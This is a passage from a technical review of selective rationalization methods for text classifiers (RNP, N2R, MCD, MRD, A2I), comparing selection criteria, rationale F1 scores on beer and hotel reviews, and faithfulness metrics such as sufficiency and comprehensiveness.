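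1. The predictor learns to predict the label from the selected rationale, without changing the selector.
2. The predictor's parameters stay fixed while the selector learns to minimise −log ‖Enc(Z)‖₂, along with the usual penalties for length and scattered words.

If the predictor were not fixed in the second step, the encoder could lengthen every vector by enlarging its own weights. The label influences the selector only through what the encoder has learned, which probably makes the selector less likely to learn a code than under RNP. If the encoder responds strongly to dashes, the selector is rewarded equally for picking one from a positive or a negative review, so training does not directly reward it for matching the punctuation it picks to the label.

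### Familiar inputs and low-rank weights

The case for the norm starts with a single layer that multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W. Each entry of the output is the dot product of x with one column of W, which is zero if the two are perpendicular. If W has low rank, its columns cover only some of the possible directions. An input along those directions produces an output with a large norm, and an input perpendicular to all of them produces zero. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so Liu and colleagues expect the output to be close to zero for text the network has not learned to use.

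The evidence comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, then rotated the digits and added noise to the photographs. More distortion made the vectors in the later layers shorter, and less of each vector lay in the directions that the weights amplify most. The network's constant terms then dominated the output, which moved towards the best guess possible without seeing the input.

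Kang and colleagues found this drift in the predictions on eight datasets, including Amazon reviews. They also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network, and write that they cannot yet fully say when it occurs. Their mathematical analysis covers only simplified networks. N2R uses the idea to compare parts of a familiar review, whereas Kang and colleagues compared familiar inputs with distorted ones.

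To argue that the norm avoids diminishing returns, Liu and colleagues assume that every useful dimension of the input contributes equally to the output. The norm is then proportional to the genuine share of the rationale, so it should be zero when no token is genuine. The replacement experiment gave a very different result (all values are approximate):

| Task | Norm with no marked tokens | Norm with only marked tokens |
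|---|---|---|
| Beer smell | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Beer appearance | 4.45 | 4.8 |
| Hotel service | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 4.5 | 5.2 |

Random tokens produced between 64% and 93% of the full norm. Some of these tokens probably expressed opinions about other aspects, which the encoder may have learned to use. The network's constant terms also add to the norm regardless of the input. Liu and colleagues concede that their assumption may not hold in reality and rely on the upward trend, which appeared in all four tasks.

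The logarithm in N2R's loss also brings back some diminishing returns. If the norm grew in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, the second, third and fourth would lower the loss by 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29. These gains shrink more slowly than the corresponding gains in mutual information.

### Cause, spurious feature or more tokens

The brand example shows that a large norm does not always indicate a cause. Suppose an encoder outputs only one number, the natural log of the odds of a positive label. If the predictor has trained on each remark separately, a favourable smell remark gives ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 and a favourable taste remark gives ln(0.756 / 0.244) = 1.13. N2R therefore prefers the smell remark, as MMI does.

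But N2R's predictor trains only on selected text. If the selector has always picked taste remarks, an unfamiliar smell remark may have a norm near zero, so the selector keeps picking taste. RNP has the same interlocking problem, and N2R has no component that trains on the full review to break it. Liu and colleagues point out that a network trained on noise gives every input a low norm, which may keep the selector from settling on noise. This doesn't keep it from settling on taste remarks, because they do predict the label.

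The norm does not break Chang and colleagues' tie either, since the smell remark, the verdict and the palate remark all have a norm of 2.20. If the verdict agreed with the label in 95% of reviews, its norm would be 2.94, and both N2R and MMI would select it over the cause.

A large norm doesn't guarantee that the prediction uses the text. If the classifier outputs a single score, its final layer uses only one direction of the encoder's vector. A vector of length 5 perpendicular to that direction leaves the score unchanged, while a vector of length 2 along it can change the prediction. The norm therefore measures what the encoder responds to. Liu and colleagues suggest using it in future work to study pretrained encoders that have not been trained on the task.

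Selecting more tokens could also lengthen the vector if the encoder adds up token vectors, though not necessarily if it averages them. The number of tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the norm rose in the replacement experiment while that number stayed the same. In the main comparisons on reviews, N2R and RNP also selected nearly equal shares of the text. But Liu and colleagues did not report how the norm changes when only the number of tokens changes.

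Liu and colleagues' most relevant evidence on spurious features comes from a task in which the network classified photographs of birds as waterbirds or landbirds. In the example they show, RNP selected a small part of the bird and a large area of water, while N2R selected the whole bird. Across the dataset, 46.1% of N2R's selected pixels lay on the bird, compared with 33.3% of RNP's. This is a clear improvement, but more than half of N2R's selection was still background. They did not count how often either method selected water, and they planted no spurious clue in the review experiments.

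### Adding the norm to the label loss

The combined method, MMI+N2R, keeps RNP's label loss and adds the norm to the selector's objective:

minimise cross-entropy − log ‖Enc(Z)‖₂ + Ω(M).

Liu and colleagues expect the label loss to guide the selector early on, when it has found little of the rationale, and the norm to help it find the rest. Rationale F1 was as follows:

| Task | MMI (RNP) | N2R | MMI+N2R |
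|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer smell | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The selector evidently does not need the label loss to find good rationales. Adding it to N2R gains only 0.6 to 2.6 points, and N2R's standard deviations range from 0.6 to 2.1. The averages also don't show that N2R completes half-found rationales, since F1 would also rise if N2R found the right passage in more reviews. Comparing N2R with RNP only on reviews where RNP found part of the passage would test this explanation more directly.

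### Criteria from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods still depend on the label loss. Dai and Goebel train a small selector and predictor to match the selection probabilities and predictions of a larger pair, the teacher. They also train the small pair on the label loss directly. Because the teacher was trained on that loss too, the small pair can learn any spurious features the teacher selects.

Ruggeri and Signorelli, whose genetic search appeared at a conference in 2025, turn the objective around:

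minimise Ω(M) subject to: lowest label loss from Z ≤ lowest label loss from X + ε.

The rationale should be as short and unbroken as possible while predicting the label almost as well as the full text, within a tolerance of ε. In the brand example, the smell remark meets this condition at any tolerance, and the taste remark meets it only if ε is at least 0.33 bits. The condition still measures information about the label, so the criterion is a constrained form of MMI. It also has diminishing returns by design, because once the loss is within the tolerance, completing the rationale brings no further benefit.

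Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, move further from MMI. They look for the smallest part of the input that keeps the model's own predicted class the same. Their network predicts from the full input and also scores each feature, selecting those above a threshold. A second pass keeps the selected features and changes the rest, and the training loss is

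prediction loss + λ · faithfulness loss + ξ · size of the selection.

The faithfulness loss penalises a second prediction that disagrees with the first. Bassan and colleagues define three versions of the criterion, which differ in how they change the unselected features. The first replaces them with a fixed filler, and the second draws them from a probability distribution. The third searches within set limits for the change most likely to alter the prediction.

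These versions can treat spurious text differently. Suppose a model predicts correctly in the brand example, and both remarks in a review are favourable. When a neutral filler replaces either remark, the model still predicts "positive" from the other, so each remark is sufficient, although the loss favours the smell remark because it gives a more confident prediction. If the search can freely rewrite the unselected text, the taste remark is no longer sufficient, because the search can make the smell remark unfavourable. The smell remark remains sufficient because rewriting the taste remark does not change the predicted class.

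That advantage disappears if the model relies on taste, because the criterion explains the model's prediction, not the reviewer's score. The criterion's aim is also opposite to N2R's when text is redundant, because it keeps only one of two clauses that are each enough to produce the prediction.

*TEFM* (2026) describes a partial departure from MMI for structured data. An autoencoder, a network that compresses each record, produces an internal vector E(X), and a language model makes the prediction. The mask has to preserve the prediction, which a small classifier imitates during training, but it must also keep

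‖E(M ⊙ X) − E(X)‖²

small. This term rewards keeping whatever the autoencoder represents, whether or not it predicts the label. Unlike N2R, it compares the direction of the vector as well as its length, so a long vector that points the wrong way earns no reward. But if the full record's vector contains a spurious feature, the term rewards the mask for keeping it.

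## The criteria compared against human-annotated rationales

Researchers usually compare selection criteria by checking the selected tokens against tokens that human annotators marked as relevant. Precision is the share of selected tokens that the annotators marked, and recall is the share of marked tokens that the criterion selected. Rationale F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Most of the scores come from four papers with Wei Liu as lead author. Liu and colleagues tested MCD in 2023, MRD in 2024, and A2I, which attacks the predictor to expose codes, in 2025. *Breaking Free from MMI* tested N2R, also in 2025.

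### Annotated beer reviews are nearly all positive

| Task | Original training reviews, positive / negative | Less correlated training reviews, positive / negative | Annotated reviews, positive / negative | Share of text marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 202,385 / 12,897 | 16,891 / 16,891 | 923 / 13 | 18.5% |
| Beer smell | 172,299 / 30,564 | 15,169 / 15,169 | 848 / 29 | 15.6% |
| Beer palate | 176,038 / 27,639 | 13,652 / 13,652 | 785 / 20 | 12.4% |
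| Hotel location | 7,236 / 7,236 | none | 104 / 96 | 8.5% |
| Hotel service | 50,742 / 50,742 | none | 101 / 99 | 11.5% |
| Hotel cleanliness | 75,049 / 75,049 | none | 99 / 101 | 8.9% |

When Liu and colleagues train on the original beer reviews, they balance the classes by using only as many positive reviews as negative ones. The annotated reviews remain mostly positive, so rationale F1 on beer mostly measures how well a selector finds the reasons for praise. Suppose a selector picked the right sentence in every positive appearance review and a single comma in every negative one. Its selections would reveal the label perfectly, but it would lose only about 1% of its score.

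Accuracy is hard to interpret for the same reason. Every hotel accuracy in the A2I comparison is a multiple of 0.5%, which is consistent with testing on the 200 annotated reviews. If the beer accuracies also come from annotated reviews, a predictor that always output "positive" would reach 98.6% on appearance, more than any system in these comparisons.

The main experiments use GRUs, which are small recurrent networks, as encoders and truncate reviews to 256 tokens. The scores for MCD, MRD and N2R are averages over five random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and other random aspects of training. A2I's text results come from a single seed.

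### The highest score that a sparsity level allows

Suppose a selector picks a share s of the text and annotators marked a share a. Then

F1 = 2 × (share of the text that both picked) / (s + a).

The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two shares, so the highest possible F1 is

2 · min(s, a) / (s + a).

On appearance, where annotators marked 18.5% of the text, a selector that picks 10% of the text can score at most 20 / 28.5, or about 70 out of 100, even if every selected word is right. The limit is 96 when it picks 20%, and falls to 76 at 30% because the rationale then has to include more unmarked words. These limits are approximate because they treat all the reviews as one long text.

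A rationale's F1 is the highest F1 possible at its length, multiplied by its precision if it is shorter than the marked text or by its recall if it is longer. F1 scores at different sparsity levels are therefore not comparable. On the appearance aspect, RNP's F1 fell from 73.5 to 70.3 as the sparsity level rose from 20% to 30%, although its recall rose from 77.4 to 94.3.

Small differences in rationale length also affect the ranking. At the 30% level on appearance, MRD had an F1 of 73.5 and RNP 70.3, although RNP had slightly higher recall of the marked text (94.3 against 93.3). MRD scored higher because it selected less of the text, 28.6% against 31.2%.

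### Scores on the original beer reviews

The table gives rationale F1 from the 2024 comparison, with standard deviations across runs in brackets. The last column shows the highest possible score at exactly the stated sparsity level.

| Aspect and sparsity level | RNP | INVRAT | Inter_RAT | MCD | MRD | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10% | 60.0 (1.2) | 36.2 (0.6) | 54.6 (0.7) | 63.9 (1.2) | 65.7 (1.1) | 70 |
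| Appearance, 20% | 73.5 (1.8) | 62.8 (1.1) | 68.6 (0.4) | 82.3 (0.5) | 84.1 (1.5) | 96 |
| Appearance, 30% | 70.3 (1.9) | 53.4 (0.3) | 60.8 (0.4) | 73.4 (0.4) | 73.5 (0.5) | 76 |
| Smell, 10% | 43.5 (21.7) | 40.1 (1.6) | 51.1 (0.8) | 65.8 (0.8) | 68.1 (1.9) | 78 |
| Smell, 20% | 67.7 (2.4) | 37.5 (0.6) | 52.8 (0.1) | 72.8 (0.9) | 73.6 (1.3) | 88 |
| Smell, 30% | 53.9 (5.4) | 33.8 (1.8) | 49.6 (0.7) | 60.4 (0.4) | 61.2 (0.8) | 68 |
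| Palate, 10% | 52.4 (1.2) | 39.5 (1.0) | 40.2 (0.5) | 53.1 (1.9) | 63.5 (1.9) | 89 |
| Palate, 20% | 47.0 (2.1) | 33.5 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.7) | 50.5 (1.8) | 54.1 (1.7) | 77 |
| Palate, 30% | 34.0 (7.0) | 32.3 (1.3) | 32.8 (0.1) | 42.9 (1.8) | 43.0 (3.7) | 58 |

MRD has the highest score in every row, but its average lead over MCD is only 2.4 points. The clearest difference is on palate at 10%, where MRD leads by 10.4 points and the standard deviations are 1.9. This lead is far larger than chance differences between runs would explain. On the same aspect at 30%, the lead is only 0.1 points.

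Even the palate result depends partly on how MCD measures dependence. The MCD scores in this table use KL divergence. In 2023, MCD with Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 58.0 on palate and 65.9 on appearance, both at 10%. The first score would roughly halve MRD's lead, and the second is slightly above MRD's. Choosing the better version of MCD after seeing the scores gives it an unfair advantage, but the choice of divergence changes MCD's scores by about as much as MCD and MRD typically differ.

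On smell at 10%, RNP averages 43.5 with a standard deviation of 21.7, which is what four runs near 54 and one near zero would produce. If that is what happened, MRD's lead over a successful RNP run would be about 14 points, not 25. The rest of the gap would reflect RNP's risk of failing altogether, which is a real disadvantage but a problem of training more than of rationale quality.

On the hotel reviews, the criteria's scores are closer together. At 10%, MRD led RNP by 3.0 points on location, 3.2 on service and 1.0 on cleanliness. It outscored MCD in all nine hotel comparisons. On cleanliness at 10%, however, MRD scored 36.6, below the 37.6 of NIR, a method that adds noise to the rationale during training. The paper's table still marks MRD's score as the best. All the methods scored far below the limit of about 94 in that comparison.

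### The same baseline with different scores

RNP's score on appearance at 10% rose from 23.6 in the 2023 comparison to 60.0 in the 2024 one, although both use the original beer reviews. The 2023 paper copied its RNP score from Yue and colleagues. The 2024 paper credits only its INVRAT and Inter_RAT scores to them, so its RNP score apparently comes from a new run.

The rerun selected 11.3% of the text instead of the nominal 10%, but this accounts for only about 4 of the 36 points. Most of the increase comes from precision, which rose from 32.4 to 79.2. Better training settings are a plausible cause, since RNP is sensitive to how fast its two networks learn. Class balance is another possible cause. Yue and colleagues relied on the unequal label frequencies of the beer data, which suggests they may have trained on unbalanced reviews. But Liu and colleagues say they prepared the data in the same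 way, so this is only a guess.

The stronger RNP baseline reduces MCD's average lead over RNP across the nine beer settings from 30.8 points with the copied scores to 7.0 with the new ones. The new RNP scores are also higher than FR's scores from the 2023 comparison in six of the nine settings, although FR was designed to improve on RNP.

Hotel service shows the same effect. In 2023, MCD scored 47.8 and RNP scored 33.5, with the RNP score copied from the 2022 FR paper. In the 2024 comparison at 10%, MCD scored 44.7 and RNP scored 43.1, so MCD's lead shrank from 14.3 points to 1.6.

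This also weakens the evidence for A2I. Its largest reported gain, 13.6 points on hotel service, uses the same copied score of 33.5. Measured against the 2024 RNP scores, A2I's gains at 10% fall from 4.6 to 0.3 points on location, from 13.6 to 4.0 on service, and from 4.8 to 0.8 on cleanliness.

The new RNP outscores the copied results for INVRAT in all nine beer settings and for Inter_RAT in eight, although both methods add a causal component meant to improve on RNP. The causal components may not be harmful, because both methods usually beat RNP in the comparison by Yue and colleagues. More likely, the new and copied scores come from training procedures of different quality.

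The scoring may differ too. Precision times the selected share should equal recall times the marked share, since both equal the share of text that is both selected and marked. For the group's own methods, this holds to within about a point in the cases above. For INVRAT on palate at 10%, a precision of 34.9 implies a recall of about 28, but the reported recall is 45.6. Either INVRAT selected more than 10% of the text, or Yue and colleagues used different annotations or a different way of averaging.

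One research group produced most of the comparisons, so its methods share code, data preparation and tuning habits. This makes comparisons between MCD, MRD and N2R cleaner than comparisons with copied results, but the same researchers chose how much effort to put into each baseline. Only the test reviews are annotated, so anyone who tuned a method by its rationale F1 would be tuning it on the test set.

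Poor tuning also affected a baseline outside this group. CR's lead over FR in the test with added punctuation disappeared when Zhang and colleagues corrected FR's learning rate.

### A2I and N2R on less correlated reviews

The 2025 papers use beer reviews with weaker correlations between aspects, so their scores do not belong in the same table as those for MCD and MRD. A2I is an addition to an existing method. With RNP and FR, it produced the following F1 scores, each from one run:

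| Aspect and sparsity level | RNP | RNP with A2I | FR | FR with A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10% | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Appearance, 20% | 72.1 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| Appearance, 30% | 65.7 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| Smell, 10% | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Smell, 20% | 49.8 | 54.5 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Smell, 30% | 52.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Palate, 10% | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
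| Palate, 20% | 58.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 53.7 |
| Palate, 30% | 41.5 | 43.7 | 40.1 | 44.2 |

If correlations between aspects were RNP's main problem, it should do better here than on the original reviews. It does on palate at all three sparsity levels, even with half as many training reviews. But it does worse on appearance at all three levels and on smell at two. A single run may have gone badly. On smell, for example, RNP scored 14 points lower at 20% than at 10%, although the highest possible score is greater at 20%.

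*Breaking Free from MMI* tested A2I again, with five seeds and about 15% of the text selected:

| Task | RNP | Inter_RAT | A2I | N2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 (2.1) | 51.4 (3.2) | 67.1 (1.3) | 72.7 (2.1) |
| Beer smell | 65.8 (10.4) | 59.0 (2.1) | 67.6 (2.5) | 68.7 (1.1) |
| Hotel service | 46.8 (1.4) | 32.8 (1.1) | 47.1 (1.5) | 48.6 (0.6) |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 (0.8) | 33.6 (2.1) | 36.5 (0.7) | 39.8 (0.6) |

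A2I now improves on RNP by only 0.3 to 1.8 points, compared with an average of 4.4 points on beer reviews in the A2I paper. The two results use different sparsity levels, but the smaller gain is probably also due to a better-trained RNP.

N2R's advantage over RNP is much larger than the variation between runs on appearance and cleanliness, but not on smell, because RNP's standard deviation there is 10.4. This comparison is fairer than most, since the researchers tuned the training settings for RNP and then used them unchanged for N2R. They kept Inter_RAT's original settings, except those for length, and found its training very unstable.

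N2R also had the highest reported F1 on a set of long film reviews, which averaged 774 words. It scored 37.4 (standard deviation 1.9), against copied scores of 35.7 for Inter_RAT and 34.9 for A2R. But A2R's reported precision of 48.7 and recall of 31.9 have a harmonic mean of 38.5, so its 34.9 is probably an average of the F1 scores for each review. N2R's score matches the harmonic mean of its average precision and recall. By that method, A2R would score slightly higher than N2R.

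### Larger encoders, worse rationales

GRUs are far weaker than pretrained language models such as BERT, so replacing them should help. It often does the opposite. The 2023 paper compares encoders on the less correlated appearance reviews, with about as much text selected as the annotators marked:

| Encoder | RNP | FR | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 72.3 | 82.8 | 80.1 |
| ELECTRA | 13.7 | 14.6 | 85.2 |
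| BERT | 14.7 | 29.8 | 87.1 |

The researchers used a small version of ELECTRA, another pretrained model. Randomly chosen words would score about 18.5 in this test, and RNP scored lower than that with either pretrained encoder. MCD had a large lead only with the pretrained encoders. With a GRU, FR scored higher than MCD.

The failure does not occur on every task. In the group's own run with ELECTRA, FR scored 56.7 on smell but 11.3 on palate, which is close to chance. MCD scored 82.3 on smell and 61.6 on palate. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models overfit easily and that spurious correlations make this worse, but they still advise researchers to test their claims on small models until someone understands the problem.

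MRD did not benefit from BERT in the same way. At a sparsity level of 10%, the results with BERT were:

| Method | Appearance | Smell |
|---|---|---|
| RNP | 25.2 (1.7) | 32.0 (2.5) |
| A2R | 34.3 (1.4) | 41.2 (3.3) |
| INVRAT | 36.7 (2.1) | 33.2 (2.6) |
| CR | 39.0 (1.5) | 49.1 (2.8) |
| N2R | 49.9 (2.5) | 57.6 (4.5) |
| MRD | 54.6 (8.8) | 55.1 (4.5) |

With GRUs, MRD had scored 65.7 and 68.1, so using BERT lowered its score by 11 to 13 points. MCD's 87.1 is not directly comparable with MRD's 54.6, because a 10% rationale like MRD's cannot score above about 70 on appearance. Precision is a better comparison, at 75.0 for MRD with BERT and about 87 for MCD if it selected as much text as the annotators marked. The training reviews differ here too, since MRD used the original ones.

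The top four rows come from Zhang and colleagues. The MRD and N2R papers both copy them, but MRD was trained on the original reviews and N2R on the less correlated ones, so at least one of the comparisons mixes datasets. The scoring also appears to differ, since the harmonic means of CR's reported precision and recall are 41.3 and 51.9, higher than its listed scores. Using these would reduce MRD's lead over CR on smell from 6.0 points to 3.2, which is less than MRD's standard deviation.

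The A2I paper compares its own BERT results with a different set of scores from Zhang and colleagues, obtained without the penalty for scattered words. In that set, CR scored 28.0 on appearance, 39.0 on smell and 26.5 on palate. FR with A2I scored 33.6, 40.5 and 33.3, respectively.

### Accuracy with a small share of the text

Dai and Goebel also worked with pretrained encoders, but they reject overlap with human annotation as an objective measure. They evaluate rationales by how well a model can predict from a limited share of the input. They tested REKD, their method of training small models with a larger teacher, on IMDB film reviews. With about 10% of the tokens selected, the average accuracy over ten seeds was:

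| Encoder | Full text | Rationale | Rationale, with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (the teacher) | 91.4% | 91.2% | not applicable |
| BERT-small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| BERT-mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

The small models trained with a teacher predicted better from a tenth of the review than the versions trained without one did from the full text. This does not show that shorter input helps, because the teacher could explain the improvement. A fairer comparison would train both versions with a teacher.

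Images leave more room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 96.8% on whole images to 79.7% on about 15% of the patches. With a teacher, it reached 93.6%.

A model can lose little accuracy and still select mostly text that the annotators did not mark. In the results from Zhang and colleagues, RNP with BERT predicted the appearance label with 91.5% accuracy, but its rationale F1 was only 25.2. *Breaking Free from MMI* reports 93.0% accuracy for a BERT classifier that uses the whole review. The film review results, in which BERT-base lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, therefore do not establish that RNP's design works without difficulty with BERT.

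### Llama as a rationale extractor

*Breaking Free from MMI* also compares N2R with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model that writes out a label and quotes a rationale. In one setup, the researchers gave the model two example reviews with their labels and rationales, and in the other, they fine-tuned it on the classification labels. They set no target length because language models count poorly.

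Recall, precision and the marked share give an estimate of how much text the fine-tuned model selected:

| Task | N2R: F1 | Fine-tuned Llama: precision | Recall | F1 | Estimated share selected | Llama with two examples: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 72.7 | 86.3 | 46.2 | 60.2 | 10% | 15.7 |
| Beer smell | 68.7 | 73.2 | 50.6 | 59.8 | 11% | 20.6 |
| Hotel service | 48.6 | 77.3 | 40.6 | 53.3 | 6% | 48.3 |
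| Hotel cleanliness | 39.8 | 54.9 | 31.3 | 39.9 | 5% | 41.1 |

N2R has a clearly higher F1 than the fine-tuned Llama on beer and a similar or slightly lower F1 on hotels. But N2R selected about 15% of the text in every task, while Llama selected less and was more precise in all four. On appearance, selecting 10% of the text limits F1 to about 70, which explains part of the gap.

At similar selection lengths on the beer reviews, Llama was slightly better than RNP with A2I on appearance and worse on smell. RNP with A2I, trained on the same less correlated reviews, scored 57.8 on appearance and 66.6 on smell while selecting about 10% of the text. On hotel service, Llama appears much more efficient than MRD. It found 40.6% of the marked words by selecting about 6% of the text, while MRD selected 10.5% of the text to find 44.3%.

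With only two examples, Llama did well on hotels but about as badly on beer as random selection would. On beer, it may have judged the general sentiment of the review instead of the aspect it was given. For example, when the task was to explain the appearance rating, it quoted praise for the balance of the taste and for the beer overall. Fine-tuning could correct this error.

The A2I paper also reports results comparable to those of the same Llama model. These comparisons are a poor guide to current language models, because Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024 and its scores in the table have no standard deviations. Llama can also use the whole review to predict a label, so its prediction may depend on words it does not quote.

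## Tests of faithfulness and causality beyond human annotation

Researchers who propose causal selection criteria test them mainly by measuring overlap with human annotation. There is a reasonable case for this, because a selector that follows the correlation between aspects loses overlap. An annotator marks the sentence about smell because it describes the smell, and ignores the sentence about palate however well it predicts the smell score in the training data. In the brand example, the remark that an annotator would mark is also the causal feature.

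Measuring the overlap between a model's rationales and human ones doesn't test whether changing the text changes the label or the prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which presents a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, states that such agreement measures plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on the marked text.

Rationale F1 and faithfulness can differ widely. Suppose a selector uses a hidden code, picking all 15 words of the smell sentence plus one punctuation mark that signals the label. Its rationale F1 is about 97, yet the predictor may use only the punctuation mark. If a predictor instead relies on taste remarks and the selector picks exactly those, the rationale is faithful, but its F1 on smell is zero.

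Annotators also disagree about what to mark. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority, the average F1 was 0.80 on film reviews and 0.62 on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Lei and colleagues had warned in 2016 that what counts as a rationale can be ambiguous.

DeYoung and colleagues distinguished faithfulness from agreement with humans, but they scored select-then-predict models only on agreement because they considered such models "inherently faithful". Two papers dispute that assumption.

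### Summary or evidence

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe two natural ways to read a highlighted passage. A reader may take it as a summary, made before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence, picked afterwards to support a decision that could have used the whole text. The design of RNP suggests a summary, but its training doesn't guarantee either reading, because the selector can infer the label first and then pick text that leads the predictor to it.

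Their example is a film review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. If "Iran" predicts a negative label better than "disappointed" does in the training data, a selector trained to imitate human rationales could infer the label from "Iran" and pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would then change the prediction, although the predictor never receives either word. An annotator would probably still approve of the rationale.

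Jacovi and Goldberg also trained a separate network to predict a model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. With masks from the model of Lei and colleagues, it predicted the decision correctly for 69.1% of IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the model's own predictor infers the decision from the mask. A selector that chooses words only for their content could produce the same result if, for instance, positive reviewers tend to give their verdict earlier in the text.

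They argue against making rationales more plausible as a remedy, because users want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. They propose instead to predict from the full text, select a passage, and verify that the same model makes the same prediction from the passage alone. This guarantees that the passage supports the decision, but not that it contains all the evidence the model used. It also gives up RNP's guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction.

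### A selector that nobody understands

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, make the broader objection that a rationale model can look sensible while its decision still comes from a classifier that nobody understands. They imagine an ordinary classifier that labels the full text, followed by a selector that encodes the label in the number of words it picks. To make this less obvious, the selector could instead pick the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the label. A single network could then learn to imitate the classifier and selector together.

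Some researchers compare a rationale to the internal vector from which an image classifier makes its final prediction. Such vectors also have some interpretable structure, but researchers rarely accept them as explanations because the network that produces them is opaque. By this standard, changing the selection criterion doesn't make a model interpretable if its selector is still an opaque network.

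Their experiment replaced single words in film review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Human raters judged that 91 of 100 sampled replacements preserved the sentiment. Zheng and colleagues considered only replacements that left the prediction unchanged, and tested two models:

| Model | Rationale changed | Two or more words changed | Share of changes at the replaced word |
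|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, as in RNP | 22.6% | about 1% | 78.3% |
| Continuous relaxation, from Bastings and colleagues | 33.5% | 8.0% | 29.6% |

Most changes involved only one word, so the instability is milder than the first column suggests. Most of the second model's changes affected words that nobody had edited, which is more troubling. Graduate students with machine learning experience tried to match rationales to the original and edited sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, close to the 40 expected from guessing. Zheng and colleagues show that these selectors are hard to predict, but they do not show that the selectors encode the label.

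### Confidence with and without the rationale

To measure faithfulness for models that can use the whole text, DeYoung and colleagues use two scores. Let m(·) be the model's probability for the class it predicts from the full text x, and let r be the rationale:

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when it is given only the rationale, and comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed. A good rationale has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. For example, a model might give a film review a 70% probability of being positive. If the probability falls to 40% without the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.3. If it falls to 65% with the rationale alone, sufficiency is 0.05.

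Sufficiency resembles MCD's training objective, and comprehensiveness resembles MRD's. When a selector scores well on the metric that resembles its training objective, the score therefore partly reflects successful optimization.

Faithfulness scores measure what text a model relies on, whether or not that text causes the label. For example, suppose two classifiers predict the smell label for a review that praises both smell and taste. One uses only the smell remark and gives the positive label a probability of 0.9. The other uses only the taste remark and gives the same label 0.756. Each gives 0.5 if the remark it uses is missing.

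| Classifier relies on | Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Overlap with annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | Smell remark | 0 | 0.4 | Full |
| Smell | Taste remark | 0.4 | 0 | None |
| Taste | Smell remark | 0.256 | 0 | Full |
| Taste | Taste remark | 0 | 0.256 | None |

For the second classifier, the rationale that scores better on one kind of test scores worse on the other. The film-review results in *ERASER* are similar. DeYoung and colleagues scored tokens by attention weights, by gradients, and with LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions on altered texts. Attention agreed best with the annotators and LIME worst, but LIME had the highest comprehensiveness (0.187) and attention the lowest (0.129).

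RNP is harder to test because its predictor has never been trained on full reviews, so the predictor's own output on a full review, m(x), means little. If researchers test the whole system instead, the selector makes a new selection from the shortened text.

### Texts the model has never been trained on

Even an ordinary classifier is usually not trained on reviews with most of their words missing, so a drop in confidence may reflect the strange input as well as the lost evidence. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a classifier trained on single words. If the test replaces a word with a mask token that never appeared in training, the classifier's output for that token depends largely on its starting weights and training settings. The word's measured importance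 then depends on them too, although users expect it to reflect what the model learned from the data.

Their remedy is to train on both full and shortened texts. Each batch includes a second copy of every text with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, picked at random. This made the models much more robust to missing words but lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six datasets. MCD and MRD already train their predictors on one kind of shortened text each, but the texts are shortened by the selector rather than at random.

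Hsia and colleagues deliberately exploited the same weakness. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a full text, a rationale or the text left after removing one. A wrapper then passed full texts to the original classifier, but output complete confidence for rationales and none for the remaining text. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's predictions or rationales for full texts. Even random rationales reached 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. An honest researcher wouldn't build such a wrapper, but readers can't tell from the scores whether an improvement comes from one or from a better explanation.

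Which faithfulness score to use remains an open question. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity as competing definitions that can rank the same explanations differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly and each substitute measure rests on different assumptions.

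### A score that depends on the context

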